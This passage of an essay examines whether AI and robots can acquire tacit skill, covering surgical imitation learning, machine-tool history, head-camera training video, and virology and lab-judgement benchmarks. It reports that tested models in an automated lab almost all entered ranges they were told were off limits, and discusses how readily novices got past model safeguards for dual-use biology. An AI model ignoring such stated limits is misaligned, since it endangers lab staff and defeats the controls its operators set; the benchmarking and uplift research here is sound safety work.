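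The demonstrators were two experienced research assistants with no clinical role, whom a surgical resident had trained. This suggests that people can learn the hand movements in this part of the operation without years of surgical practice, at least on a normal organ that someone has already dissected. It also means that we can learn little from the robot's success about whether a machine can acquire the manual skill that distinguishes an expert surgeon.

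### Tests on live animals

In July 2026, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* reported on gallbladder operations in live pigs. Surgeons were controlling the robots (Cockerill, *World First*, 2026), which had not learned to perform surgery.

Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy on live animals. They built a small sensor unit that clips onto the shaft of an ordinary hand-held instrument and records its angle, its depth and how far its jaws are open. A surgeon who wore no trackers and worked as usual removed the appendix from live rabbits. The training data consisted of 849 demonstrations from four rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. Most were rehearsals, and the surgeon actually divided the appendix only once per animal.

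The team then ran the policy on two robot arms in four other live rabbits, using an instrument that cuts tissue with electric current. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation to the policy, and could take over at any moment. In three of the rabbits, the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints halted the robot before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

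The surgeon had to press the key because the software meant to recognise the phase from video matched her judgement on only 24.6% of the steps. The system could make the right movements for each phase but could not reliably identify which phase it was in.

Yee and colleagues also found clear evidence of the problem Ross and colleagues describe. They compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator before choosing one. In one series, they let training change progressively more of the image-processing network. The policy's average error in predicting the surgeon's actions in unseen recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A policy can therefore predict an expert's recorded actions more accurately while becoming less safe in the situations its own actions create.

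Small flaws in the recordings mattered too. The depth sensor in an early version of the unit lagged about a third of a second behind the angle sensor. When the team trained a policy without correcting for the lag, it safely lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated runs instead of 81%, even though its prediction error was slightly lower.

The team concludes that a policy for live tissue must train on live tissue, because starting from a policy trained on rabbit cadavers made little difference once they had enough live recordings. This shows that live recordings were sufficient, but it doesn't show that a policy trained only on cadavers would have failed. With four animals and one day of testing, the study is best read as a demonstration that the method can work.

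### Pooling recordings from many robots

For more than a decade, the main public dataset of surgical robot movements contained about three hours of demonstrations. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 780 hours of video with matching movement data, from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. Operations on human patients make up 499 hours, and CMR Surgical, which makes the Versius robot, contributed 489 of those.

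Nelson and colleagues used the surgical part of this collection to train GR00T-H, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. They tested it on stitching a silicone pad, from picking up the needle to tying the knot. GR00T-H finished 5 of 20 attempts, and three comparison models finished none. All 20 attempts completed the first two stages, but only 12 completed the third, in which the robot pushes the needle through.

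Pooling also reduced how much new data the model needed. After about two hours of demonstrations of the stitching task, GR00T-H scored about 47% on the separate stages, as did one of the comparison models with the same amount of data. With about six hours, GR00T-H reached 73% and that model reached 50%. The general-purpose robot model on which the team had built GR00T-H reached 37%, so experience with other objects was evidently a poor substitute for recordings of surgery.

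The researchers tested GR00T-H separately on each of 29 steps in stitching pork belly, and it succeeded 64% of the time on average. It succeeded every time at tying knots but only 20% to 30% of the time at cutting the thread. If the steps were independent, the model's chance of completing all 29 in a row would be less than one in 100,000. Nelson and colleagues did not test GR00T-H on live tissue, and they say it cannot detect or respond to unexpected events such as tearing.

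The benefits of pooling may not carry over to every robot. When Yee and colleagues adapted GR00T-H to their appendix task, the model never closed the robot's jaws on tissue in the simulator. The comparison was not quite fair, because the winning policy received information about the phase of the operation and GR00T-H did not.

Researchers are also using the recordings to build simulators. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) describes a model, trained on 32 of the datasets, that generates video of what would happen if a robot made a given movement. Teams could use such a simulator to see how a policy behaves after its own mistakes without harming an animal. But when Nelson and colleagues tested this model, its video was less accurate for real tissue, where policies most need testing, than for practice materials.

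Robots in ordinary clinical use are far behind this research. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that most commercial systems still count as having no autonomy.

### General models as surgical observers

General AI models might have picked up some surgical knowledge without any special training. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 models with SurgKnowBench, a benchmark that combines 11 public datasets covering seven kinds of operation. Given still images and short sequences, the models had to identify the instruments, actions and phase of the operation, and make two expert judgements.

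The models did poorly even at description. The best model scored 26.1% at naming instruments, on a measure that gives rare instruments as much weight as common ones. Always guessing the most common instrument scored 13.5%. For identifying the phase of the operation, always guessing the most common phase was more accurate than any of the models.

One of the expert judgements was whether the surgeon had achieved the "critical view of safety", three criteria that surgeons check before clipping and cutting during a gallbladder removal. Some models were right 71.2% of the time, but only because they always gave the most common score. GPT-4o-mini and a medical model called Lingshu-32B made a more dangerous error, often marking criteria as met when the human raters had given low scores. They were right only 15.6% and 9.4% of the time, compared with 32.8% for random guessing.

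The models also rated the surgeon's skill. Zhang and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the human raters on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.08 on the safety check and 0.14 on skill.

They then gave models a reference library of 74,315 items from textbooks, guidelines, tutorial videos and case records, along with a tool that outlines objects in an image, and tested them on 952 hard cases. The fairest comparison ran five models with and without the tools and changed nothing else. With the tools, all five got better at naming instruments and actions, but on the expert judgements some improved and others got worse. Guideline text sometimes made a model abandon a correct reading of the image.

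Polanyi's medical students had similar trouble applying their textbooks at the bedside. The library seems to have contained useful material, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that 57% to 82% of the top search results were relevant to the models' queries. But the models often asked the wrong question or failed to connect the answer to the image. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the library from that of the outlining tool.

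The results are also weak evidence about the best current AI. *How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026) notes that the benchmark has been accepted at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but that the only commercial models tested with the library were two small, inexpensive ones. The safety check also used only 96 cases. A stronger model might do much better, so these scores don't establish a limit on what general models can learn about surgery.

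### Recognising skill and having it

Software that learns from movement data can be much better at judging surgeons. Ballo, Billato and colleagues studied 234 recordings of surgeons using a robot to dissect the gallbladder. According to STITCHES's summary of the study, *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026), software using only the movement data distinguished attending surgeons, who are fully qualified, from trainees with a score of 0.97 out of 1.

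Experience strongly affects how surgeons move, even if they cannot describe the difference. But a program can detect this effect without having the skill itself. A few features, such as how often the surgeon hesitates, may be enough to classify a surgeon as experienced or inexperienced. A policy that controls a surgical robot has to produce the right movement at every moment, including after its own mistakes.

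Seniority is also an imperfect measure of skill. When the researchers used the movement data to predict the operations' outcomes, the score was only 0.72, the same as for clinical details alone. Combining the two raised it to 0.75. Some of what distinguishes experienced surgeons may therefore be habit that makes little difference to patients, although outcomes also depend on many things other than the dissection.

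Such a program might help by showing which trainees need more practice. To help a trainee improve, it would also have to identify what she should do differently, and a score for how closely she resembles a senior surgeon doesn't include that information.

### What the recordings leave out

Force data is scarce. Nelson and colleagues mention force measurements in only one of their 119 datasets, which covers ultrasound scanning. The sensor unit that Yee and colleagues built records where an instrument goes but not the resistance the surgeon feels through the handle.

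The lack of touch may matter less when the demonstrator was using a robot. *How Surgeons Master Robots* (Nandi, 2026) explains that surgeons at a console work from video without tactile feedback. The policy can therefore receive much the same information as they did. But a surgeon who has handled tissue directly may be able to judge tension from how the tissue stretches, whereas a policy has to learn this from the images alone.

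A small set of recorded operations may contain no examples of a rare complication. The Versius recordings include 99 gallbladder removals. If a complication occurs in one operation in 500, there is about an 82% chance that none of the 99 contains it. Researchers can stage a missed grasp to get more examples, but not a serious bleed in a patient. They can also make the gap worse by leaving out difficult cases. Hansen and colleagues excluded abnormal anatomy, which made sense for a first dataset but removed some of the cases in which a surgeon's judgement matters most.

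Recordings also leave out the reasons for a choice. The log shows which tube the surgeon clipped, but not what made her sure it was the right one. Five of the pooled datasets track where the operator was looking, which gives some idea of what the operator noticed but not what they concluded. The log may show the same few seconds of stillness whether a surgeon stops because the anatomy looks wrong or because she is waiting for a new instrument. To find out which, someone would have to play her the video and ask.

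## Machining and laboratory automation: copying the worker or redesigning the task

In the 1940s, long before surgical robots, inventors in the United States and Canada made machine tools that recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them. The method worked, but industry soon dropped it in favour of machines that followed written instructions and needed no recording. Both approaches are still in use, and laboratories have added a third, in which an AI model finds a good method by trial and error. The three rely on the expert's know-how to very different degrees, so they help to test premise 3 of the argument from missing skill, that an AI system cannot supply what its training data lack.

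### Recording a machinist

On a conventional machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, the machinist works the controls by hand and judges how fast and how deep to cut the metal. In *Forces of Production*, Noble (1984) traces how American industry automated this work after the Second World War. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, took up the problem in 1946 and the next year had a working system, which they called record-playback. Someone made the first part by working the controls by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The tape then drove motors that repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch.

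Nobody had to interview the machinist. Peaslee noted that the tape would record even the adjustments people made without thinking, such as small corrections as the cutting tool wore down. Engineers could also edit the recording, for example to remove the pauses in which the machinist measured the part. Noble likens the method to later player pianos, which reproduced a pianist's touch and phrasing as well as the notes.

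But a tape records the result of a judgement, not the ability to make it again. If the machinist had corrected for a worn cutter, the tape would repeat the correction even with a sharp one. Noble observes that enthusiasts for the system overlooked the likelihood that the metal, the temperature and the state of the tool would differ on replay. In GE's early demonstrations, the engineers did the machining themselves, so nobody learned how well a tape could preserve a master machinist's work.

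### Why numerical control replaced it

In numerical control, a programmer works from a drawing to determine every movement the machine must make, and writes these down as numbers, which a tape feeds to the machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in September 1952, with money from the US Air Force. Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards that somebody had prepared, thread by thread, from a drawing on graph paper.

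Writing out every instruction for a numerically controlled machine tool was expensive. In the mid-1950s, two economists at MIT asked workshops in New England what they would charge to make a set of sample parts by conventional methods. Most of the parts had cost MIT more to make by numerical control, chiefly because of the programming. However, the workshops' estimates varied so widely that the comparison was not very reliable, and the economists' final report still called numerical control competitive.

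Noble thinks companies preferred numerical control to record-playback mainly because it gave managers control. GE had lost a bitter strike in Schenectady in 1946, and record-playback would have left the planning of each job with machinists, who were prominent in the union. A visitor from a machine tool company summed up his objection to record-playback as "Do what I say, not what I do". Earl Troup of GE told Noble that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Noble also cites a 1968 study of British factories by Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, which found that machinists had kept control of the work and their usual pay scale only where they still programmed the machines by hand or by recording.

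GE's staff gave other reasons. Any error in a template carried over to the tape, and the motors added more errors during recording and playback. Customers thought a system with about 200 electronic valves was too complicated for a workshop. GE sold its controls only to machine tool builders, who had little desire to make their designs obsolete. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that required a machine to move in five directions at once, movements no machinist could make by hand.

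Complexity can't be the main explanation, because MIT's machine was complex too. A rival inventor counted 250 valves and 175 relays in it. Unlike record-playback, numerical control had a customer willing to pay for years of further development. Lecture notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* put the military's spending on development alone at $62 million. The Air Force wanted difficult shapes, which was a sound technical reason to give up on copying, since record-playback could only capture movements a machinist was able to make. But Noble estimates that machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking. His explanation is more plausible for those jobs, though much of his evidence about motives comes from what GE's staff remembered decades later.

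Noble's critics mostly dispute what happened to skill afterwards. In a December 1984 exchange about the book in the New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order. He had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought such a machinist gained skill by planning the cuts as well as making them. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, doubted the figure because a 1983 trade survey had found that 60% of the equipment was in plants with more than a hundred employees. But he too thought Noble had overstated how far automation deskills workers. *Automation and skill* (Adler, 1987) reviewed the research of the time and concluded that automation tends to enhance skills rather than replace them when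 firms introduce it effectively.

Noble and Kuttner may both be right about the factories they knew best. In aerospace plants, programmers planned the cuts and operators minded the machines, as Kuttner acknowledged. In a small shop, one person might do both. The machine did not contain the machinist's knowledge of metal in either case. Numerical control removed the need to guide the cutter by hand, but somebody still had to choose the order of the cuts and notice when a tool was wearing out.

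### Filming people at work

Copying survived in robotics, where Noble says record-playback remained the usual method into the 1980s. GE's tape replayed one performance, whereas a robot model trained today by imitation learning generates new movements from what its camera currently shows, so it has some chance of working when the metal or the lighting changes.

It also needs far more data. Teleoperation gives the cleanest recordings but is slow. Fifty people spent a year gathering the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known collection. Many companies have therefore turned to filming people with head-mounted cameras, which requires no robot.

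Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) released *HubEgo-100K*, a collection of 10,124 hours of first-person video from 12,227 people who wore phones on their heads while doing their normal work. It covers 30 kinds of work, including bricklaying, plumbing, sewing and engine repair. In one recording, a watchmaker assembles and oils a movement for almost 15 minutes. An earlier collection, Egocentric-100K, has about ten times as many hours, mostly from factories.

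Collecting recordings of workers to train robots has become an industry. Yi's article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026), describes a sewing machinist whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan (a little over a dollar) an hour to wear a camera. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of recordings within two years, from up to 600,000 people. According to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), thousands of Indian factory workers also wear cameras, and many of them fear surveillance and losing their jobs. A packer in a textile factory in southern India told NPR that nobody had explained what the camera was for (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026).

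### How well robots learn from the videos

Video shows what a person did but contains no commands that a robot could carry out. Researchers usually bridge the gap like this:

1. Software estimates the position of the person's hands in each frame.
2. It converts those positions into the movements a robot's hand or gripper would have to make.
3. A model trains on thousands of hours of this material, learning to predict the next movements and often the next images as well.
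4. Engineers train the model further on a much smaller set of demonstrations from the robot it will control.

Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, tested whether video is a good substitute for robot recordings. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of head-camera video and another on 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot data, then gave both the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. The two models predicted movements in unseen recordings of those tasks about equally well, but on 25 unfamiliar tasks the video-trained model's error was about 20% lower. More robot data hardly helped with the unfamiliar tasks, probably because it came from a limited number of laboratories and workstations.

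They also tested the video-trained model on a real robot, which had to place a cup on a coaster, sort fruit and vegetables, and use a stamp. It succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for a model without this pretraining. The real-robot test did not include the model trained on robot data, although the study's summary reads as if the gains were over that model. The robot also did not attempt any of the 25 unfamiliar tasks, so the only evidence on those is prediction error.

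Yee and colleagues' surgical robot became less safe as its predictions improved, so prediction error can be misleading. In *EgoScale*, by contrast, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower prediction error also did better on a real robot with human-like hands. They trained the models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and tested them on tasks that included unscrewing bottle caps and picking up fruit with tongs. With the full dataset and some matched recordings of people and robots, the average success rate was 54% higher than without pretraining. The findings are compatible because Zheng and colleagues changed the amount of data, while Yee and colleagues changed which parts of the network could learn.

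More video keeps helping, but with diminishing returns. In the study by Ma and colleagues, each doubling of the hours of video reduced error by about the same amount. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours cut the error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.0234 to 0.0204. If the trend continued, the next improvement of that size would take another fiftyfold increase, to 250,000 hours. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its developers held the robot data constant and increased the human video in four steps to 7,831 hours, and success on four real tasks rose every time.

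NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model, announced in November 2026, trained on about 403,000 hours of human video, or roughly 200 years of full-time work, and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Yi (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports that as NVIDIA added human video, the model's average progress through 72 real tasks rose from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks the robot had never performed, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations of each, which took less than three minutes to record. In mid-2025, NVIDIA reported that an earlier GR00T model succeeded 15% of the time with unfamiliar objects, and 55% after training on videos of people handling them. The tests differ, so the figures give only a rough idea of the progress.

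A 95% success rate is impressive for three minutes of data but less so for a long job, because ten such tasks in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time if nobody corrected mistakes. Longer work is possible with more preparation. GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy 97 or 98 times out of 100, with a separate reasoning model to plan the steps and check the results.

Results also depend heavily on the test. The model in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which learned from 50,000 hours of human video, succeeded 92% of the time in tidy simulated scenes, 69% when the scenes varied at random, and 14% on a different benchmark, RoboDojo. Yi reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. The two tests may not have covered the same tasks, but the score suggests that general reasoning can make up for some lack of specialised practice. General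 reasoning can also be slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on another robot benchmark but took more than 18 seconds per decision.

### What a head camera misses

None of these tests resembles a skilled trade. The videos show watchmakers and mechanics, but the robots handled cups, fruit, shirts and toys. No published test has yet used HubEgo-100K to train a robot, and only 5.4% of its hours come from manufacturing and assembly. Half its contributors recorded 21 minutes or less. This variety is useful for teaching a robot to cope with new surroundings, but it is unclear whether a model could learn one craft in depth from it.

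Video also doesn't record force. The watchmaker's video shows the screws going in but not how hard he or she turns them. An employee of Objectways, an Indian company that collects such recordings, told NPR that a robot that has learned to pick up steel plates may grip them tightly without harm, but the same grip could smash a ceramic plate. Yi's article on the garment workers lists force and touch among the main limits of head-camera video, along with the differences between human and robot bodies.

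Some of this may not matter, because a robot can learn from its own demonstrations how hard to grip. But the same image can go with different forces, as when a tight bolt has stopped turning. A model trained only on images of such moments has to guess the force or learn about it some other way.

### Building a bread machine

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by changing the task. The best-known attempt to put a craftsman's skill into a machine this way is a home bread-making machine from the Japanese company Matsushita. In Gourlay's retelling, the first prototype did not make "tasty bread". Members of the engineering team then studied a master baker. One of them, Tanaka, described the important movement as a "twisting stretch", and the engineers designed the machine to work the dough in a similar way.

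The management theorists Nonaka and Takeuchi made the story famous in a 1995 book. They wrote that the team turned the baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and built it into the machine and its manual. Ribeiro and Collins tested this account in *The bread-making machine* (2007) by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the work involved. They concluded that the machine replaces only part of what a baker does, and that its makers and users supply the rest. For instance, the makers choose the loaf's size and write recipes to suit it, while the user measures the ingredients and decides whether the loaf is good enough to eat.

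Their argument draws on a distinction between two kinds of action. People can perform some actions with much the same movements every time, and a machine can copy these movements. Other actions, such as deciding what sort of bread would suit a particular dinner, depend on the social situation, and the right movements change with it. Kneading is mostly the first kind of action, and judging whether a loaf is acceptable is mostly the second.

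*Articulating Tacit Knowledge* reasonably asks what the phrase "twisting stretch" was good for if it did not convert the baker's skill into words. It probably narrowed the engineers' search. They could build a mechanism that twisted and stretched the dough, taste the bread and try again. The phrase would be much less useful to a beginner kneading by hand.

I find the reply by Ribeiro and Collins convincing as an account of where the baker's knowledge went.

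But someone who only wants a loaf may not care. People can now make decent bread without learning to knead, because the bread machine's makers have arranged the task so that the user doesn't have to. However, the range of results is narrower, since the machine makes only the loaves its designers planned for.

### Finding a method by experiment

To redesign a task, engineers have to understand it well enough to think of another way to do it. For trial and error, they need only a way to make many attempts and a reliable way to tell which ones went better.

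*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA announcement, describes robots that practise aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts in simulation. A robot can fail there thousands of times without breaking anything, but what it learns is only as good as the simulation of how the parts touch and slide.

In biology, trial and error usually requires real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test, run with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, of whether GPT-5 could improve a routine, harmless procedure for copying DNA. GPT-5 suggested changes, scientists tried them and reported the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to make further suggestions. The scientists tested 44 variants of one stage over five rounds and 13 variants of another in a single round. The best combination was 79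 times as efficient as the standard procedure, and three repeat experiments confirmed this.

Most of the gain came without learning by trial. The stage with only one round improved 36-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for the stage with five. In that single round, GPT-5 made its suggestions before seeing any results, so the scientists' tests selected the best of 13 guesses. The five rounds did produce something new, however. OpenAI knew of no earlier laboratory method with the same central idea, though the science behind it had already been published.

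People did a great deal to make this possible. They chose a procedure with a clear measure of success and results within a day or two. They did the bench work, and put off suggestions that needed supplies they did not have. They also caught false leads by repeating the tests of the eight most promising variants from the five rounds. The first tests had tried each variant only once, and many of the eight turned out to be less effective than they had seemed.

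A robot then did part of the work, comparing the standard procedure with one of GPT-5's early variants. It measured a 2.1-fold improvement with the variant, close to the 2.4-fold that people had measured, but its yields were about ten times lower than theirs with both procedures. The robot's results could therefore be used to compare the procedures, even though it carried out both much less well than a person.

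### What happens when conditions change

These cases count against a strict reading of premise 3. MIT's milling machine cut parts without any record of a machinist's hand movements, and GPT-5 improved a procedure without a recording of anyone doing it the improved way. A system can make up for missing data by reasoning from what people have written or by trying things and seeing what happens. But in each case people first prepared a setting in which that was enough. They supplied standard materials and a clear goal, and they dealt with whatever the system could not.

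Such settings are harder to arrange in biology than in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer almost for free. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biological test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. They describe the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

A recent benchmark, AI Scientists' Last Exam, shows that AI models can perform poorly and break safety rules even in a well-equipped automated laboratory. It connects models to real laboratory equipment and gives them harmless tasks such as mixing liquids to match a colour. Jiqizhixin's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), a report in a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results of the first 4,079 experiments, at two sites. Of the models that completed every part, GPT-5.5 scored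 highest, with 41 out of 100. None of the models fully met the safety requirements. In the colour task, almost all of them entered ranges on the way to the target that the researchers had told them in advance were off limits.

The researchers also tested how the models responded when equipment gradually became less accurate, such as a pipetting machine that started to deliver more or less liquid than the model had specified. The models often detected that the results were off and adjusted the next amounts to compensate, whereas GE's tape could not adjust for a worn cutter. But an experienced technician would suggest stopping to recalibrate the machine, and the models rarely did.

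## Written and image tests of laboratory judgement

Connecting AI models to real laboratory equipment is slow and expensive, so most of what researchers know about the models' laboratory judgement comes from questions a model can answer on a screen.

### Turning a bench problem into a question

A written test can cover only what someone has put into words, so test designers ask experts for problems they have met at the bench that have answers hard to find in print. A model that answers such a question correctly has either learned know-how that people seldom write down or worked out the answer from what they do write down. The first possibility counts against premise 2 of the argument from missing skill (that the skill is largely missing from the training data), and the second counts against premise 3 (that an AI system cannot supply what its data lack).

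The TEA laser would make a good question of this kind. An examiner could describe a laser that will not fire, mention that its capacitor stands on the bench, and ask for the most likely cause. Someone who had built one would recognise the problem, but a physicist who had not might still work out the answer by thinking about inductance and would get the same mark.

Such questions suit relational tacit knowledge, which experts can put into words once a problem brings it to mind. Somatic knowledge is harder to test. The Glasgow physicist who thought the band of grease on his thread looked too thin could not have said how thick it needed to be. A photograph might test whether someone else can see that the band is too thin, and some of the newer tests include images.

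### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities released in 2025. Virologists wrote the questions. Chow explains in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a typical question describes an experiment and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow that AI models were already known to be good at academic information. His team wanted to know whether they could also interpret images and supply the know-how that scientists learn from more experienced colleagues.

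PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, scored 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Scores were rising quickly, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improving from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions.

These figures are easy to misread because of how the test is marked. Each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. If every question had six statements and test-takers judged each one independently, they would need to judge about 78% of statements correctly to score 22.1%, and about 87% to score 43.8%. Real questions are less uniform, but the experts clearly knew more than their average score suggests, and the model's lead was smaller than the doubled score implies.

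Models have improved since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a new model from the company Reflection, with 12 other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers used the 107 questions in the July 2026 version of the VCT that need no images. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, and Beam tied for third with 52%. Experts averaged 21.1% on the same questions.

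The 2026 figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2025, because Reflection left out the 172 questions that require images. The 2026 figures therefore do not measure whether the models have practised visual judgement. The comparison also omits closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so it does not show the best current score.

Multiple-choice questions might overstate a model's ability because the right answer is among the options. Another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, avoids this by asking for written answers to questions about research scenarios. The best of the 13 models scored 47.9%, while biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14%. Three AI models marked the answers against experts' notes, which could introduce errors. Still, the tested models' lead over the biologists does not seem to depend on having a list of options.

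The organisations behind these results have different interests. SecureBio works to prevent pandemics, and Jia and colleagues argue on its behalf that relying on people's lack of laboratory experience is a weak security strategy, which high scores support. Reflection argues that releasing Beam adds no risk beyond what comparable open models already pose, and a score close to its competitors' supports that. But the company cautions that the VCT does not show whether a model helps anyone do better in a laboratory.

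### Novices with LLMs and novices with the internet

To measure uplift, researchers have to give the model to people. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the VCT. Most of the team came from SecureBio, which had written several of the sets, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

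Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet with AI features turned off. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without LLMs. Participants had up to 90 minutes per question in four of the task sets, four to six hours in three others, and 13 hours for the longest task. Those with LLMs could consult several mid-2025 models and compare their answers.

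After statistical adjustment, novices were right about 5% of the time with the internet alone and just over 17% with LLMs. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. The success rate with LLMs was about 3.4 times the rate with the internet alone (the risk ratio), which is still a large effect.

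On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with LLMs. The 5.1% may be little better than guessing, since tossing a coin for each statement would get about 6% of four-statement questions right and 0.1% of ten-statement ones. An hour and a half of searching therefore helped little, which supports the designers' claim that the answers are hard to find, at least for people who do not know what to look for.

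LLMs did not help on the longest task, a virology problem in several parts. The internet group averaged 58.2% and the LLM group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given both groups the key scientific paper. If so, LLMs may have helped on the other tasks partly by leading people to the right source, rather than by supplying unpublished know-how. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is hard to interpret.

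Novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On the VCT, for example, they scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2%. The experts did better on the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs or ask colleagues. The shorter time probably doesn't explain much, since novices without LLMs did badly even with an hour and a half. The ban on asking colleagues may matter more, because the laser builders relied on such help and a virologist with a failing experiment can often get it too. The study therefore shows that a novice with an LLM can beat an expert working alone, but not that an LLM is better than the help an expert normally has.

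### When the model does better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model alone outscored novices who had several models to choose from. In the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

The novices evidently rejected some good answers or never got them. Most (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That makes sense on a test where the models are more accurate than the user, but deference would be a bad habit with a model that was often wrong.

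People with LLMs were also overconfident. When they reported 100% confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet group. They had access to some expert knowledge but lacked the judgement to tell when they had found it. In a laboratory, they would eventually learn from a failed experiment that something was wrong, though not necessarily what.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, on which novices with LLMs scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that some questions were online in full. A few participants noticed this, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

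Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, the measures that developers use to stop models from helping with dangerous work. This figure is uncertain evidence for their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, because people may run into a refusal and not mention it, and software inferred much of the data from what participants wrote.

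Another limitation is that all the results on the written and multiple-choice tests came from ten people. Some had experience of evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than most novices would. The large gap between the two conditions is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size could be quite different in another group.

### Reading raw laboratory data

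Researchers usually choose their clearest images for publication, so a test that uses figures from papers may be easier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports that OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. A model receives material such as microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings, and must read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

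GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest model, earned 66.7% of the available marks when allowed to reason at length. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. OpenAI says a higher score does not mean that a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. It says models still need to improve at interpreting images, checking experimental controls and taking account of an experiment's context.

In one published failure, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified two patterns among the samples in an image but confused what each pattern meant in the experiment and chose the wrong bacterial colony. General models had similar trouble applying guidelines to surgical images.

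In the other case, the model had to count colonies. It missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the 12% figure understates how many mistakes the model made. On another plate they might cancel completely, and anyone who checked only the total would think the model had counted well.

OpenAI helped design the test and sells the models tested, so it has a commercial reason to publish a benchmark on which its new model does much better than its old one. The examples of failure count in OpenAI's favour, and a scientist deciding what to check will find them more useful than the average score.

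### Choosing the next experiment

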